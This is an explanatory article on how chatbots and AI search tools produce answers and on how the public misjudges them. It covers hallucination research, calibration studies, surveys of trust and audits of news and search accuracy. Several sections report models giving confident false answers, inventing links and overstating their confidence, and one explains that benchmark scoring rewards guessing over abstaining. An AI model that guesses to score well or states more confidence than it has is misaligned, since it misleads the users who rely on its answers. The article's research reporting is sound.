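# Public misunderstanding of what chatbots can and cannot do, and its role in spreading misinformation

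## How chatbots answer questions, and how misplaced trust is measured

A chatbot is a program, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, that answers in conversation. It runs on a large language model, a statistical model of how words follow one another, built from an enormous body of text. Many people now ask chatbots factual questions they once typed into a search engine. Search engines have also adopted the technology, and in most countries Google now places an AI-written summary, called an AI Overview, above its ordinary results.

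People form beliefs about chatbots as they use them. Some assume that a chatbot looks up every answer, or that it will admit when it does not know. Others dismiss chatbots as tools that just make things up. When these beliefs are wrong, people accept wrong answers or reject right ones. They can also pass the wrong answers they accept on to others as misinformation, which is false or misleading information spread with or without intent to deceive.

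### How a model writes an answer

A language model produces text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. Given the user's question, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The program picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. It relies on patterns the model learned in training and doesn't check the answer against a store of facts unless it also runs a search.

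Some patterns in the training text are far stronger than others. Spelling, grammar and the capitals of countries recur throughout it, so models rarely get them wrong. A private person's birthday may appear once or never, and no rule leads from a name to a date. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) proved in a simplified setting that a model fresh from this first stage of training should have an error rate on such facts at least roughly equal to the share that appeared exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

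The proof relates writing to an easier task, telling valid statements from invalid ones. Any language model can be used as a classifier for this task by counting a statement as valid if the model gives it more than some threshold probability. The model's error rate in writing is then, roughly, at least twice its error rate in classifying. For example, each person has one right birthday and 364 wrong ones. If nothing in the data separates the right date from the wrong ones, the model will make errors when classifying birthdays and therefore also when writing them.

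A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a language model presents as fact, including an invented source. For the preprint *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because the real date is in autumn.

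Each of those three answers is well formed, which is why hallucinations are hard to spot. A person who gives an exact date without hesitating has usually learned it somewhere. A language model writes fluently because it has learned patterns that recur throughout its training text, but it may base the date on very little in that text, and the reader can't tell this from the sentence.

"Autocomplete" is an incomplete description, because developers train the model further after the first stage, partly to reduce such errors. They can train it to write "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues argue that the industry's tests discourage this. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, giving it earns $p$ points on average and abstaining earns zero, so answering scores higher on average whenever $p$ is above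 zero. If a wrong answer instead loses $L$ points, answering earns $p - (1-p)L$ on average, which is positive only when $p$ exceeds $L/(1+L)$. With a penalty of 3 points, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

The team tried this on four leading models from late 2025, using 4,326 short factual questions, and told the models the scoring rule in advance. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero, which is worse than if they had declined every question.

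Researchers disagree about whether hallucination can be eliminated, and much of the disagreement depends on how they count abstentions. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can match the truth on every possible input. In *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI responds to the general claim that hallucinations are inevitable by arguing that a model can avoid them by abstaining. Both positions can be true, because "I don't know" is presumably also a mismatch under Xu's definition, even though a user would welcome that answer.

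Some recent models abstain more often. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a benchmark of factual recall, put the hallucination rate of Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 4% in autumn 2026. This rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did *not* answer correctly, with partial answers and refusals making up the rest. A model that answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 10 wrong and declines 30 has a hallucination rate of 10 out of 40, or 25%, though only 10 of its 70 answers were wrong. The most accurate model on the same benchmark, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, got 68% of the questions right.

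### What a web search adds, and where it fails

An AI search tool finds web pages and writes an answer from them, usually with links. According to Google's guide for website owners, the system turns the user's question into several related queries, retrieves pages from the search index, and generates a response from their contents. For a question about a lawn full of weeds, the queries might include "best herbicides for lawns" and "remove weeds without chemicals".

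Searching the web helps with missing knowledge, since a birthday that is absent from the training text may still be on a web page. But chatbots don't always search. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) sent the same 1,000 prompts to models from four companies. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-chat ran a search for 14% of them and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 83%. A user who assumes that a chatbot has looked something up may therefore be right with one product and wrong with another, even when asking the same question.

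Searching did not always improve the answer. When the researchers switched search off for the prompts where GPT-5.3-chat had used it, the average factuality score fell from 3.50 to 2.81 on a five-point scale. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, it rose slightly, from 3.29 to 3.41. An AI model graded the answers, and human graders came within a point of it only 67 to 77% of the time, so Claude's small rise deserves little weight. Grading error is less likely to explain GPT's larger drop.

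When a chatbot searches the web, errors can enter at several points. The query may miss the relevant page. The chatbot may rely on a poor page, or on the short preview in the results list without opening the page, which *SearchAuditor* (2026) classifies as "unverified source reliance". It may also find a sound page but misstate its contents. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) distinguishes such misreadings from cases where the model ignores the page it retrieved and writes from its training patterns. A reader cannot tell these errors apart from the answer alone.

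How a chatbot chooses web pages is mostly hidden from users as well. Amani and colleagues also studied 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users. ChatGPT's searches returned about 43 links per prompt, and its answers cited about four. Reddit and YouTube ranked at the top of the search results for ChatGPT and Grok but were not among the top sites for Claude.

Links in chatbot answers are weaker evidence than they appear to be. Fewer than half of the claims in these answers were supported by the link right after them. Others were supported by a different link in the same answer, or by a page that the tool had fetched but not cited. For at least 15 to 20% of claims, the researchers found no support in any page the tool had cited or fetched, and those claims also scored lowest for factuality.

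Chatbots can generate plausible web addresses for pages that never existed, just as they generate other text. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested the links from ten systems, mostly models from 2024 and 2025, and found that between 5 and 18% were dead. Some dead links lead to real pages that have gone offline, so the researchers looked each one up in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, and counted it as invented if the archive had no copy. By this measure, 3 to 13% of all the links were invented. The archive is incomplete, so a missing copy is good evidence that an address was invented, but not proof.

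The system that gave the most links per question, 113 on average, also had the highest share of invented ones. Amani and colleagues used the same categories on newer models and found that only 1 to 2% of links were invented. The question sets differ, but this error seems to be getting less common. It is also the easiest to catch, because a reader only has to click the link, whereas checking whether a working link supports the claim requires reading the page.

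### Why confident wording is a weak guide

If the text of an answer reliably showed whether it was correct, users could trust the confident answers and check the hesitant ones. Researchers test for such a signal by asking a model to estimate the probability that each answer is correct, then comparing those estimates with how often the answers are correct.

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) compared stated confidence with accuracy for eleven models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were correct 79% of the time, but the gap varied with difficulty. In one test, the models guessed the age at which a person would die, given the person's sex and an age already reached, and stated how likely the guess was to be within a certain number of years. The true probabilities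 came from official life tables. With a margin of one year, stated confidence was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%. With a margin of twenty years, confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%. Confidence fell on harder questions, but not nearly enough, so the models were most overconfident where users would most need a warning, and underconfident on easy questions.

A more extreme case comes from research mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 open conjectures that it rated itself at least 50% likely to settle. Its average forecast was 61.7%, but it settled 10.3%, about a sixth of that. Settling that many open conjectures is still remarkable. Some of the gap comes from the study's design, because selecting problems the model rated itself likely to solve favors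 those where it overestimated its chances. The result is weak evidence of how the same model does on everyday facts.

Part of the cause is the training that turns a raw language model into a chatbot. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared six openly available models before and after that training. It raised accuracy by 3.7 points on average but made the match between confidence and accuracy markedly worse. The trained models also gave an answer 16 to 27 points more confidence when it was presented as their own rather than the user's, depending on how the researchers asked. One likely reason is that human raters, whose preferences steer this training, often favour confident and fluent answers over hedged ones, as *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes. When a chatbot states its confidence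 as a percentage, that number is also generated text. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that a model has learned how people express confidence, which is different from how often they are right.

Few users ask chatbots for percentages. They judge confidence from the wording, but hedges are also unreliable. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) found that the same hedging phrase accompanied quite different levels of internal confidence from one set of questions to another. For example, "probably" may indicate a different level of confidence in an answer about history than in one about medicine. Readers' confidence in an answer also often exceeds the model's.

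### Putting a number on misplaced trust

The same tools that score a model's confidence can score a person's. *Calibration* is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are correct, and the usual measure of its failure is expected calibration error, or ECE. Sort the answers into $M$ bins by confidence, for instance 0 to 10%, 10 to 20% and so on. Then

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m\bigr|$$

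where $N$ is the number of answers, $n_m$ the number in bin $m$, $\text{acc}_m$ the share of those that are correct, and $\text{conf}_m$ the average confidence in them. Zero is perfect.

Suppose a chatbot gives ten answers, seven of them correct, and a user is 90% confident in each. All ten answers fall into one bin, with an accuracy of 0.7 and a confidence of 0.9. The expected calibration error (ECE) is therefore 10/10 × |0.7 − 0.9| = 0.20, which means the user's confidence is 20 percentage points too high.

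A second user who is only 50% confident in each answer also gets |0.7 − 0.5| = 0.20, because the formula ignores the sign of the difference. But the first user is prone to *overreliance*, accepting a chatbot's answer when it is wrong, while the second is prone to *underreliance*, rejecting an answer when it is right. Michael and colleagues therefore separately report confidence minus accuracy, which would be +0.20 for the first user and −0.20 for the second.

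*Mind the Confidence Gap* (Chhikara, 2025) reports an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.45 for GPT-4o on short factual questions, 35% of which it answered correctly. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested fifteen newer models on 200 multiple-choice questions and found ECEs from 0.067 to 0.344. A human volunteer, with internet access and one minute per question, scored 0.053. The best models are therefore not far behind a careful person on this kind of test, although one volunteer is too few for a firm comparison. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question.

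Calibration still leaves out something important to users. Ana and Ben, for example, each accept seven of the same ten answers.

| | Correct answers accepted (of 7) | Wrong answers accepted (of 3) | Total accepted (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Ben | 5 | 2 | 7 |

Ana and Ben might well both rate their trust in the chatbot at seven out of ten, which matches how often it is right, so their ratings would not reveal any misunderstanding. Yet Ana accepted all seven correct answers and none of the three wrong ones, while Ben accepted five of the correct answers (71%) and two of the wrong ones (67%), hardly better than choosing at random. Ben lacks Ana's *discrimination*, the ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones, regardless of how much a person trusts the chatbot on average.

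ECE can miss this too. If Ben states 70% confidence in every answer, he is perfectly calibrated and his ECE is zero, even though he has no idea which three are wrong. The Brier score, which ffrench-Constant and colleagues prefer, does reflect this. It averages the squared distance between each stated probability and the outcome, counting a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Ben scores 0.21. Ana scores a perfect 0 if she is certain that the answers she accepts are right and the others are wrong.

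Models can have Ben's problem too. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) reports a narrow test of whether six leading models could pick out a teenager's writing. For five of them, stated confidence either was unrelated to whether their answers were right or tended to be higher when they were wrong.

Measuring how well people tell right answers from wrong ones requires knowing which answers were wrong and what each person did with them, and most research on public trust does not collect both. A survey can show what people believe about chatbots and what they say they do, but showing that a belief is mistaken also requires a measure of the chatbots' accuracy. Researchers get this measure from audits, in which they put set questions to a live product and grade the answers. The results apply only to those questions and that version of the product. Because products change within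 months, comparing an old audit with a new survey can suggest a gap between belief and accuracy that no longer exists.

Experiments come closest to the case of Ana and Ben, because researchers choose which answers are wrong and can randomly assign people to see a warning or a link. But participants usually have little at stake and know that someone is watching. Usage records, such as browsing histories and donated conversations, show what people do in ordinary life, including whether they clicked on a source, but not whether they believed the answer. Reports of single cases can trace a chatbot's false answer to the person who repeated it and then to whoever acted on it, but they don't show how many false answers did not spread.

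## Surveys of what people believe about chatbots

Pollsters have asked people what a chatbot does with a question and how much they trust its answer. Most of these polls are American, and small differences in wording can change the results a lot.

### What people think a chatbot is doing

In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, a Washington think tank, and the polling firm Tavern Research surveyed 2,301 American adults, with a margin of error of 3.2 percentage points. They released their full data, and *How do people think AI works?* (Mishra, 2026) analyzed the responses to the questions about how chatbots work. Most respondents knew what the tools are for, with 86% picking writing and answering questions with text over choices such as controlling robots.

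Far fewer knew how the tools produce their answers. The pollsters offered four accounts of what happens when someone asks a chatbot a question. The largest group, 45%, thought the chatbot looks up the exact answer in a database. Another 21% thought it follows a script of prewritten responses, and 6% thought a person in the background writes each reply. Only 28% chose the correct account, that the program uses patterns it has learned to predict which words should come next.

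The 28% who chose correctly is barely above the 25% expected from random guessing among four options. But the answers weren't random, because many more people chose the database than the hidden human. Regular users did no better than anyone else, with 27% choosing word prediction and 44% the database. A chatbot's reply looks the same however the program produced it, so ordinary use does little to correct a wrong idea of how it works.

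Respondents understood training somewhat better. When asked how AI learns to write, 39% said it read huge amounts of text, 33% said programmers wrote down rules, and 23% said people typed in answers to millions of questions. The last answer is partly true, since developers use human-written answers in later stages of training.

Mishra also reports that 51% know that chatbots can make things up, which is probably an underestimate because the question asked what "hallucination" means, and people can know that chatbots invent things without knowing the term. Another 21% thought the word meant that the AI creates images in its mind. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, avoided the term in a survey three months earlier and found that a majority of Americans thought AI at least sometimes makes up things that don't exist.

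The belief that a chatbot looks up its answers is wrong when the chatbot answers without searching, but partly right for an AI search tool. The poll offered no option for searching the web and writing an answer from the results, so some people who chose the database may have meant roughly that. They would still be right only some of the time, because some chatbots search far less often than others, as Amani and colleagues found.

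The word "exact" is the more serious problem. A database returns the same record every time and returns nothing when no record matches, but DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for one man's birthday. Someone who thinks a chatbot works like a database will take a precise date as a sign that a record exists, and will expect the chatbot to give no answer when there is none.

About a fifth of Americans made the opposite mistake, greatly underestimating chatbots by believing that they follow a script. A script contains only replies written in advance, so a person who believes in one has little reason to ask a chatbot an unusual question, and some reason to doubt a correct answer to it. No script could have settled the open mathematical conjectures that ChatGPT settled for Khaitan and colleagues.

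Mishra suggests that people trust chatbots too much because they believe chatbots look up answers in a database. This remains a conjecture, because his analysis doesn't compare the trust of people who chose the database with that of people who chose word prediction. Some of Kelley and colleagues' respondents did reason this way. One never checked AI's answers because AI tools "provide responses from existing data available on the web", and another trusted AI because they thought it had access to the whole internet. But a third, who also thought AI drew on the web, did check because anyone can post anything on Reddit. Believing that a chatbot looks things up may therefore raise or lower trust, depending on how much a person trusts the source.

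For *Where Information Comes From*, the Center for News, Technology & Innovation (CNTI) interviewed people in the United States and India who used chatbots at least weekly and followed the news, and had them share their screens as they worked. One Indian interviewee called chatbots "nothing but a library". Many said that a chatbot "knows", "thinks" or "reads". Often this was only shorthand, but it encouraged them to assume, mistakenly, that a chatbot had read and understood the pages it linked to, and that its answer must therefore agree with those pages.

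Most of CNTI's interviewees treated links as proof of accuracy and rarely opened them. One American reasoned that there was no need to double-check because it was always possible to do so. Amani and colleagues found, however, that the link right after a claim supported it less than half the time. CNTI deliberately gives no counts, because such interviews can't show how common a belief is.

Verasight's *People are not convinced AI assistants have intentions* reports a small poll in which 37% of 353 American adults said their main AI assistant probably or definitely has intentions, 47% said it doesn't, and 16% weren't sure. Researchers disagree about when it makes sense to speak of a model's intentions, so neither answer is clearly wrong.

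### How much people say they trust the answers

*Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), a chapter of the Reuters Institute's yearly Digital News Report, puts trust in news from chatbots at 20% across the countries surveyed. Trust is 44% among chatbot users and 17% among non-users. Only about one person in ten gets news from a chatbot in a given week, so the 20% mostly reflects the opinion of people who don't use chatbots for news.

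Chatbot use was higher in countries where people trusted chatbots more, and this correlation was much stronger than for social media. The institute attributes the difference to people choosing to open a chatbot but running into news on social media whether they trust it or not. Use may also build trust. One person surveyed by Kelley and colleagues checked AI's results at first but came to trust it more after using it for a long time.

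Pew Research Center, a polling organization, found in August 2025 that 45% of American adults saw AI summaries in search results often or extremely often. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports that the figure was 59% a year later. Of those who had seen the summaries, 53% had at least some trust in the information, but only 6% trusted it a lot, and 46% had little or no trust in it, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans have mixed feelings about AI summaries in search results*. Republicans and Democrats hardly differed, which is unusual for American attitudes to a source of information.

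*The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports that 15% of adults got news from chatbots at least sometimes in August 2026, up from 9% a year before. Of those who ever did, 57% said they came across inaccurate information at least sometimes. In 2025, Pew Research Center found that about half of such users had seen news they thought was inaccurate. These figures cover only the errors people noticed or thought they noticed.

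People nonetheless tend to think chatbots do them good. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026 for *Americans and AI 2026*. About half used chatbots. About three in ten of all the adults surveyed, which would be about six in ten users, said chatbots help keep them informed, and 5% said chatbots hurt. The most common reason people gave for not using chatbots was lack of interest, but worries about accuracy were also among the leading reasons.

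Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a telephone poll of 1,397 American adults in March 2026, found much less confidence. Asked how much of the time they could trust information generated by AI, 3% said almost all of the time, 18% most of the time, 49% only some of the time and 27% hardly ever. The share answering "hardly ever" was 44% among those who felt they knew hardly anything about AI and 25% among those who felt they knew a great deal.

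It isn't obvious which of these answers is right. If a chatbot is correct 80% of the time, it is correct "most of the time", and the 76% who chose a lower option were too pessimistic. But someone who can't tell which fifth of the answers are wrong might sensibly say they can trust the tool only some of the time. People can therefore give the same answer because they think the chatbot is often wrong or because they know they can't reliably spot its errors.

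Quinnipiac University also asked people whether they would rely on an AI tool, a human or both to read medical scans if the tool were proven more accurate than a human. Eighty-one percent wanted both, which is defensible because two readers may catch different errors. Another 14% wanted only the human, even though the tool would be more accurate. A scan reader isn't a chatbot, but the answers suggest that some people would still distrust AI after it was proven accurate.

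Trust also depends on the subject. In 2024 KFF, an American health policy research organization, found that 54% of adults had at least a fair amount of trust in chatbots for practical tasks such as cooking and home maintenance. The figure was 29% for health information and 19% for politics. People who used AI trusted chatbots only slightly more on health (36%) and politics (24%). Most adults (56%) weren't confident that they could tell whether information from a chatbot was true.

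Use of AI for health information has grown since then. In June, KFF (2026) found that 29% of adults turned to AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% two years earlier. An earlier KFF poll (2026) found that 32% had done so at least once in the past year. SSRS conducted that poll, interviewing 1,343 adults between 24 February and 2 March.

Fortune (2024) reported a 2024 poll in which 8% of Americans thought that chatbots' results are always or often based on factual information, the lowest figure among these surveys.

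| Survey | Who answered | What counted as trust | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fortune, 2024 | US adults | Results always or often based on fact | 8% |
| KFF, 2024 | US adults | Reliable on politics | 19% |
| Reuters Institute, 2026 | Adults in many countries | Trust news from chatbots | 20% |
| Quinnipiac University, 2026 | US adults | Can trust AI information most or almost all of the time | 21% |
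| KFF, 2024 | US adults | Reliable on health | 29% |
| Reuters Institute, 2026 | Chatbot users | Trust news from chatbots | 44% |
| Pew Research Center, 2025 | US adults who had seen AI summaries | At least some trust in them | 53% |
| KFF, 2024 | US adults | Reliable on practical tasks | 54% |

Three of the American figures come from one KFF poll, so differences in year or sample don't explain the gap between 19% and 54%. Readers learn little from a headline that "only a fifth of people trust AI" unless it also includes the question asked.

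People also doubt other sources of information, so some of their wariness about chatbots may be wariness about information in general. Only 37% of the Reuters Institute's respondents trusted most news most of the time. In the United States, AP-NORC (2026), a research center run by the Associated Press and the survey organization NORC, found that 44% had at least moderate trust in information from federal agencies, and that 37% found it easy to know whether information is true.

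### What people say they do about mistakes

The survey by Kelley and colleagues asked most directly about errors. Google and the research arm of the Ad Council, a nonprofit that makes public service advertising, surveyed 1,503 Americans between 8 and 14 May 2025. The sample matched the census on age, gender, race, region and household income. About 63% used generative AI (AI that produces text, images or video) at least rarely.

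Before mentioning mistakes, the researchers asked how trustworthy the tools' results are. More people called them trustworthy than untrustworthy, but only 11% called them very trustworthy. The researchers then asked how often the tools make mistakes. Seventy percent said sometimes, often or very often, 18% said rarely and 2% said never. Users and non-users gave similar answers, so awareness of mistakes doesn't seem to depend on having used the tools.

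Many respondents knew that AI makes mistakes but not which ones to expect. About a fifth thought that it often gets facts wrong, and a majority thought it does so at least sometimes. However, 54% also thought that it makes typos and grammatical errors at least sometimes, though these are among the errors that language models make least. Only 30% said that it never makes typos. A reader who expects wrong facts and bad spelling to go together may assume that a well-written answer was carefully researched.

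Trust was more closely associated with a person's general attitude to AI than with familiarity. People who found AI very or extremely useful had 21 times the odds of high trust compared with those who found it useless, with other factors held constant. (Odds exaggerate the difference in probability. If 10% of those who found AI useless had high trust, 21 times the odds would mean about 70% in the other group.) People who were very familiar with AI had only 2.3 times the odds of high trust compared with those who weren't familiar at all, and 2.6 times the odds of saying that it *often* makes mistakes. They seem to have trusted AI despite regarding it as fallible. Because everyone answered only once, the survey can't show whether finding AI useful leads people to trust it or the reverse.

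The researchers asked an open question about whether people checked the results, and if so, why and how. Of the 890 people who gave usable answers, 75% said they checked at least sometimes, including 13% who said they always did, and 24% said they checked rarely or never. People checked because they knew that AI makes mistakes, because the work was important, or because they didn't want to look stupid in front of colleagues. Those who didn't check said that their questions were trivial, that the answers were usually right, or that checking would defeat the purpose of using a tool to save time.

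The 75% covers several activities. Some respondents read the answer through for tone, grammar or relevance, which won't reveal a false date. Only 25% described verifying the answer, in the sense of comparing it with a source other than the chatbot's own text. That figure is a minimum, because the question was open and many replies were short, so more respondents may have checked other sources without saying so.

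Even when people do check a chatbot's answer, the source they use may be less independent than it looks. Many respondents used a search engine. *How Americans Use Search Engines to Get News* (Reed, 2026) reports that seven in ten American adults get news from search at least sometimes, often to find out whether a story is true. Because AI summaries now appear above so many search results, a person who searches to check a chatbot's answer may read a second AI-written answer and count it as confirmation. Among CNTI's interviewees, the most common way to verify a chatbot's answer was to ask another chatbot. That can expose an error that only one of them makes, but not one that both took from the same page.

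At the end of the Google survey, respondents read sample notices and highlighted the phrases they liked or disliked. "Verify the results" drew four likes for every dislike, while "AI can make mistakes" drew about 1.5. Reminders of error were thus less popular than advice on what to do. When asked what else they wanted to know, some respondents asked how often AI is wrong and on which subjects.

Kelley and colleagues conclude that companies needn't keep telling regular users that AI makes mistakes, and should instead tell them how to check its answers. Three of the five authors work for Google, which has a commercial interest in how alarming such notices are. The highlighting also measured only what people liked, and a notice that irritates people can still make them check an answer.

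### Wary, or only saying so

These surveys can be read as showing that the public has already learned to be careful. Most people expect mistakes, few trust chatbots strongly, and most users say they check the answers. On this reading, people still need better ways to check, and the larger danger may be that non-users dismiss tools that would give them correct answers.

The other reading is that people say they are wary but don't act on it. The share of Americans who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37% to 51% in a year, while trust barely moved. Chetan Jaiswal, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac University, called this gap between use and trust a contradiction. But using a source without fully trusting it isn't contradictory if the question is trivial or the user checks the answer.

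CNTI's interviews are better evidence for this reading. Well over half of the interviewees recalled getting inaccurate information from a chatbot, though few could describe an instance. The errors didn't deter them. They corrected the chatbot and tried again, though they were less patient with news organizations. They checked answers mainly when one contradicted what they already believed or when a mistake would have serious consequences.

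Survey answers about clicking through to sources can support either view. In the Reuters Institute's survey, 4% of all respondents said that they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original news source, against 19% for search engines. The chatbot figure is low partly because only 9% of people in the countries concerned use chatbots for news. Among those users, the share who click through would be a little under half, though rounding makes this a rough estimate. They were also more likely than users of search or social media to say that they clicked to verify the news or learn about the source, although wanting more detail was still the most common motive, at 51%.

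These surveys all rely on what people say about themselves, and the Reuters Institute warns that faulty memory and the wish to give a respectable answer may distort the results. Records of behavior give some reason to worry. *Google users are less likely to click on links* (Lieb, 2025) found that users clicked through to other websites less often when an AI summary appeared. In a Morning Consult poll (2025), one in ten Americans said they read only the summary.

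Respondents' wish to look responsible is especially likely to distort their answers to questions about checking, because it is obvious which answer sounds better. Kelley and colleagues asked their question about checking just after respondents had rated how often AI makes five kinds of mistake. That order may have reminded people of times they had checked and made it more awkward to admit that they don't.

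A deeper difficulty is that pollsters ask about trust in general, whereas people accept or reject one answer at a time. Two people, like Ana and Ben, can give the same reply but differ in how many wrong answers they accept and how many right ones they reject. In the Google survey, 11% of respondents said they check when a result looks suspicious or contradicts what they know. The researchers point out that this fails when the errors are hard to see. Suppose a woman gets 100 answers from a chatbot, 15 of them wrong, and only three of the wrong ones look odd to her. She checks those three and finds the mistakes, but accepts the other 12. She can still truthfully tell a pollster that chatbots make mistakes, that she trusts them only some of the time and that she checks what looks suspicious.

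## Audits of how accurate AI search tools are

Auditors have tested AI search tools on news, health, money and propaganda. They count different things as failures, so the same product can look fairly reliable in one audit and poor in another.

### News questions

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC ran one of the largest audits. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) describes how 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They asked the questions between 24 May and 10 June 2025. The questions came from real audience searches, such as why Justin Trudeau resigned, and the organizers didn't choose them to trick the tools. Some broadcasters added local questions, which brought the total to about 3,000 answers.

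The 271 journalists who graded the answers didn't know which tool had produced each one. They looked for problems with accuracy, sourcing and context, opinions presented as fact, and opinions wrongly attributed to the broadcaster. An accuracy problem counted as "significant" if it could materially mislead a reader.

Of the 2,709 answers to the shared questions, 45% had at least one significant problem. Significant sourcing problems appeared in 31% of answers and significant accuracy problems in 20%.

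The 45% can include answers in which every statement is true, such as those that give no links, so it is not an error rate. The 20% of answers with a significant accuracy problem are all part of the 45%. The remaining 25% of all answers, more than half of the 45%, had some other significant problem but no significant accuracy problem. The 31% and the 20% sum to 51%, more than the total of 45%, so some answers must have had both problems.

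Merging the figures also distorts comparisons between the tools. The last column below, calculated from the EBU's counts, covers general factual accuracy but not misquotations.

| Tool | Any significant problem | Sourcing | Factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% |

Gemini had by far the worst overall result, at 76%, but the fewest significant factual problems. When misquotations were included, the rate for all four tools was between 18 and 22%. Someone who avoided Gemini because of its overall result would have gotten better links but not more accurate facts.

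Gemini gave no direct link to a source in 42% of its answers. In 54% it used phrases such as "according to Radio France" while linking to another publisher or to nothing. The study may have encouraged this by beginning each question with a request such as "Use NPR sources where possible". The EBU suggests that Gemini may have responded by naming the broadcaster without using its pages. Few ordinary users phrase questions this way, so the 31% may be too high for everyday use. However, the broadcasters lifted the technical blocks that many of them use to keep AI tools off their sites, which gave the tools better material than they would normally have.

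Many of the factual errors were out-of-date answers. Three of the tools named Francis as pope in late May 2025, about a month after he died, and Copilot gave the date of his death in the same reply. Significant problems other than sourcing appeared in 47% of answers about the death toll of an earthquake in Myanmar, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. An audit with more questions about fast-moving news would therefore have reported worse results for the same tools.

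The share of answers with a significant problem also varied by broadcaster, from 26% to 67%. The EBU thinks some journalists may have graded more strictly than others. The broadcasters also had a stake in the outcome because AI tools compete with them for readers, though hiding the tools' names would at least have kept them from favoring one company over another.

Only the BBC had run such a test before. The share of answers to its questions that had any significant problem fell from 51% in December 2024 to 37% in mid-2025. The share with accuracy problems fell less, from 31% to 25%. In a press release, the EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but it doesn't appear to have published a repeat in 2026.

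A 2026 audit by Forum AI also combines different kinds of failure in one figure. Forum AI put more than 3,100 news questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that 90% of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, and nearly 36% contained at least one factual error. The 36% doesn't show that chatbots have got worse since the EBU's 20%, because it can include long answers whose only error is too small to mislead anyone.

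Earlier tests set a narrower task. *The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026) describes two by Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism. In the first, ChatGPT Search had to identify the sources of quotations and was "confidently wrong" in 146 of 200 cases. The second, in 2025, found that AI search engines cited the wrong news source 60% of the time. Tracing a quotation to its article is harder than answering most questions about the news, so these figures are weak evidence of how often the tools got the news itself wrong.

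### Google's AI Overviews

Unlike ChatGPT, which people choose to open, AI Overviews appear whenever Google decides to show them. Aral and colleagues ran the same 12,000 searches across 243 countries in 2024 and again in 2025, so any change came from Google rather than from different searches. AI Overviews appeared in seven countries in 2024 and in 229 a year later. In the United States, the share of searches with one rose from 42% to 67%. For searches about Covid, the worldwide share rose from 1% to 66%. Only half of the Covid overviews showed any references, compared with 92% of the others.

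In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) got a much lower figure. They ran 55,393 trending American searches in March and April 2026, and only 13.7% produced an overview. Most trending searches are names or short phrases. But 64.7% of searches phrased as questions produced an overview, which is close to the figure from Aral and colleagues.

Three audits in 2026 tested the content of Google's AI overviews. The New York Times asked Oumi, an AI startup, to check 4,326 searches from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Search Engine Land reports that the overviews were correct 85% of the time in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026. Between those dates, Google replaced the underlying model, Gemini 2, with Gemini 3.

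The share of correct answers that were "ungrounded", meaning that the linked pages didn't fully support them, rose from 37% in October to 56% in February, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*. About 40% of all the February answers were correct and fully supported, 51% were correct but not fully supported, and 9% were wrong. Oumi's own account of the same analysis, *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026), has a headline that gives the opposite impression from The Decoder's. The Decoder notes that Google told reporters the study had "serious holes".

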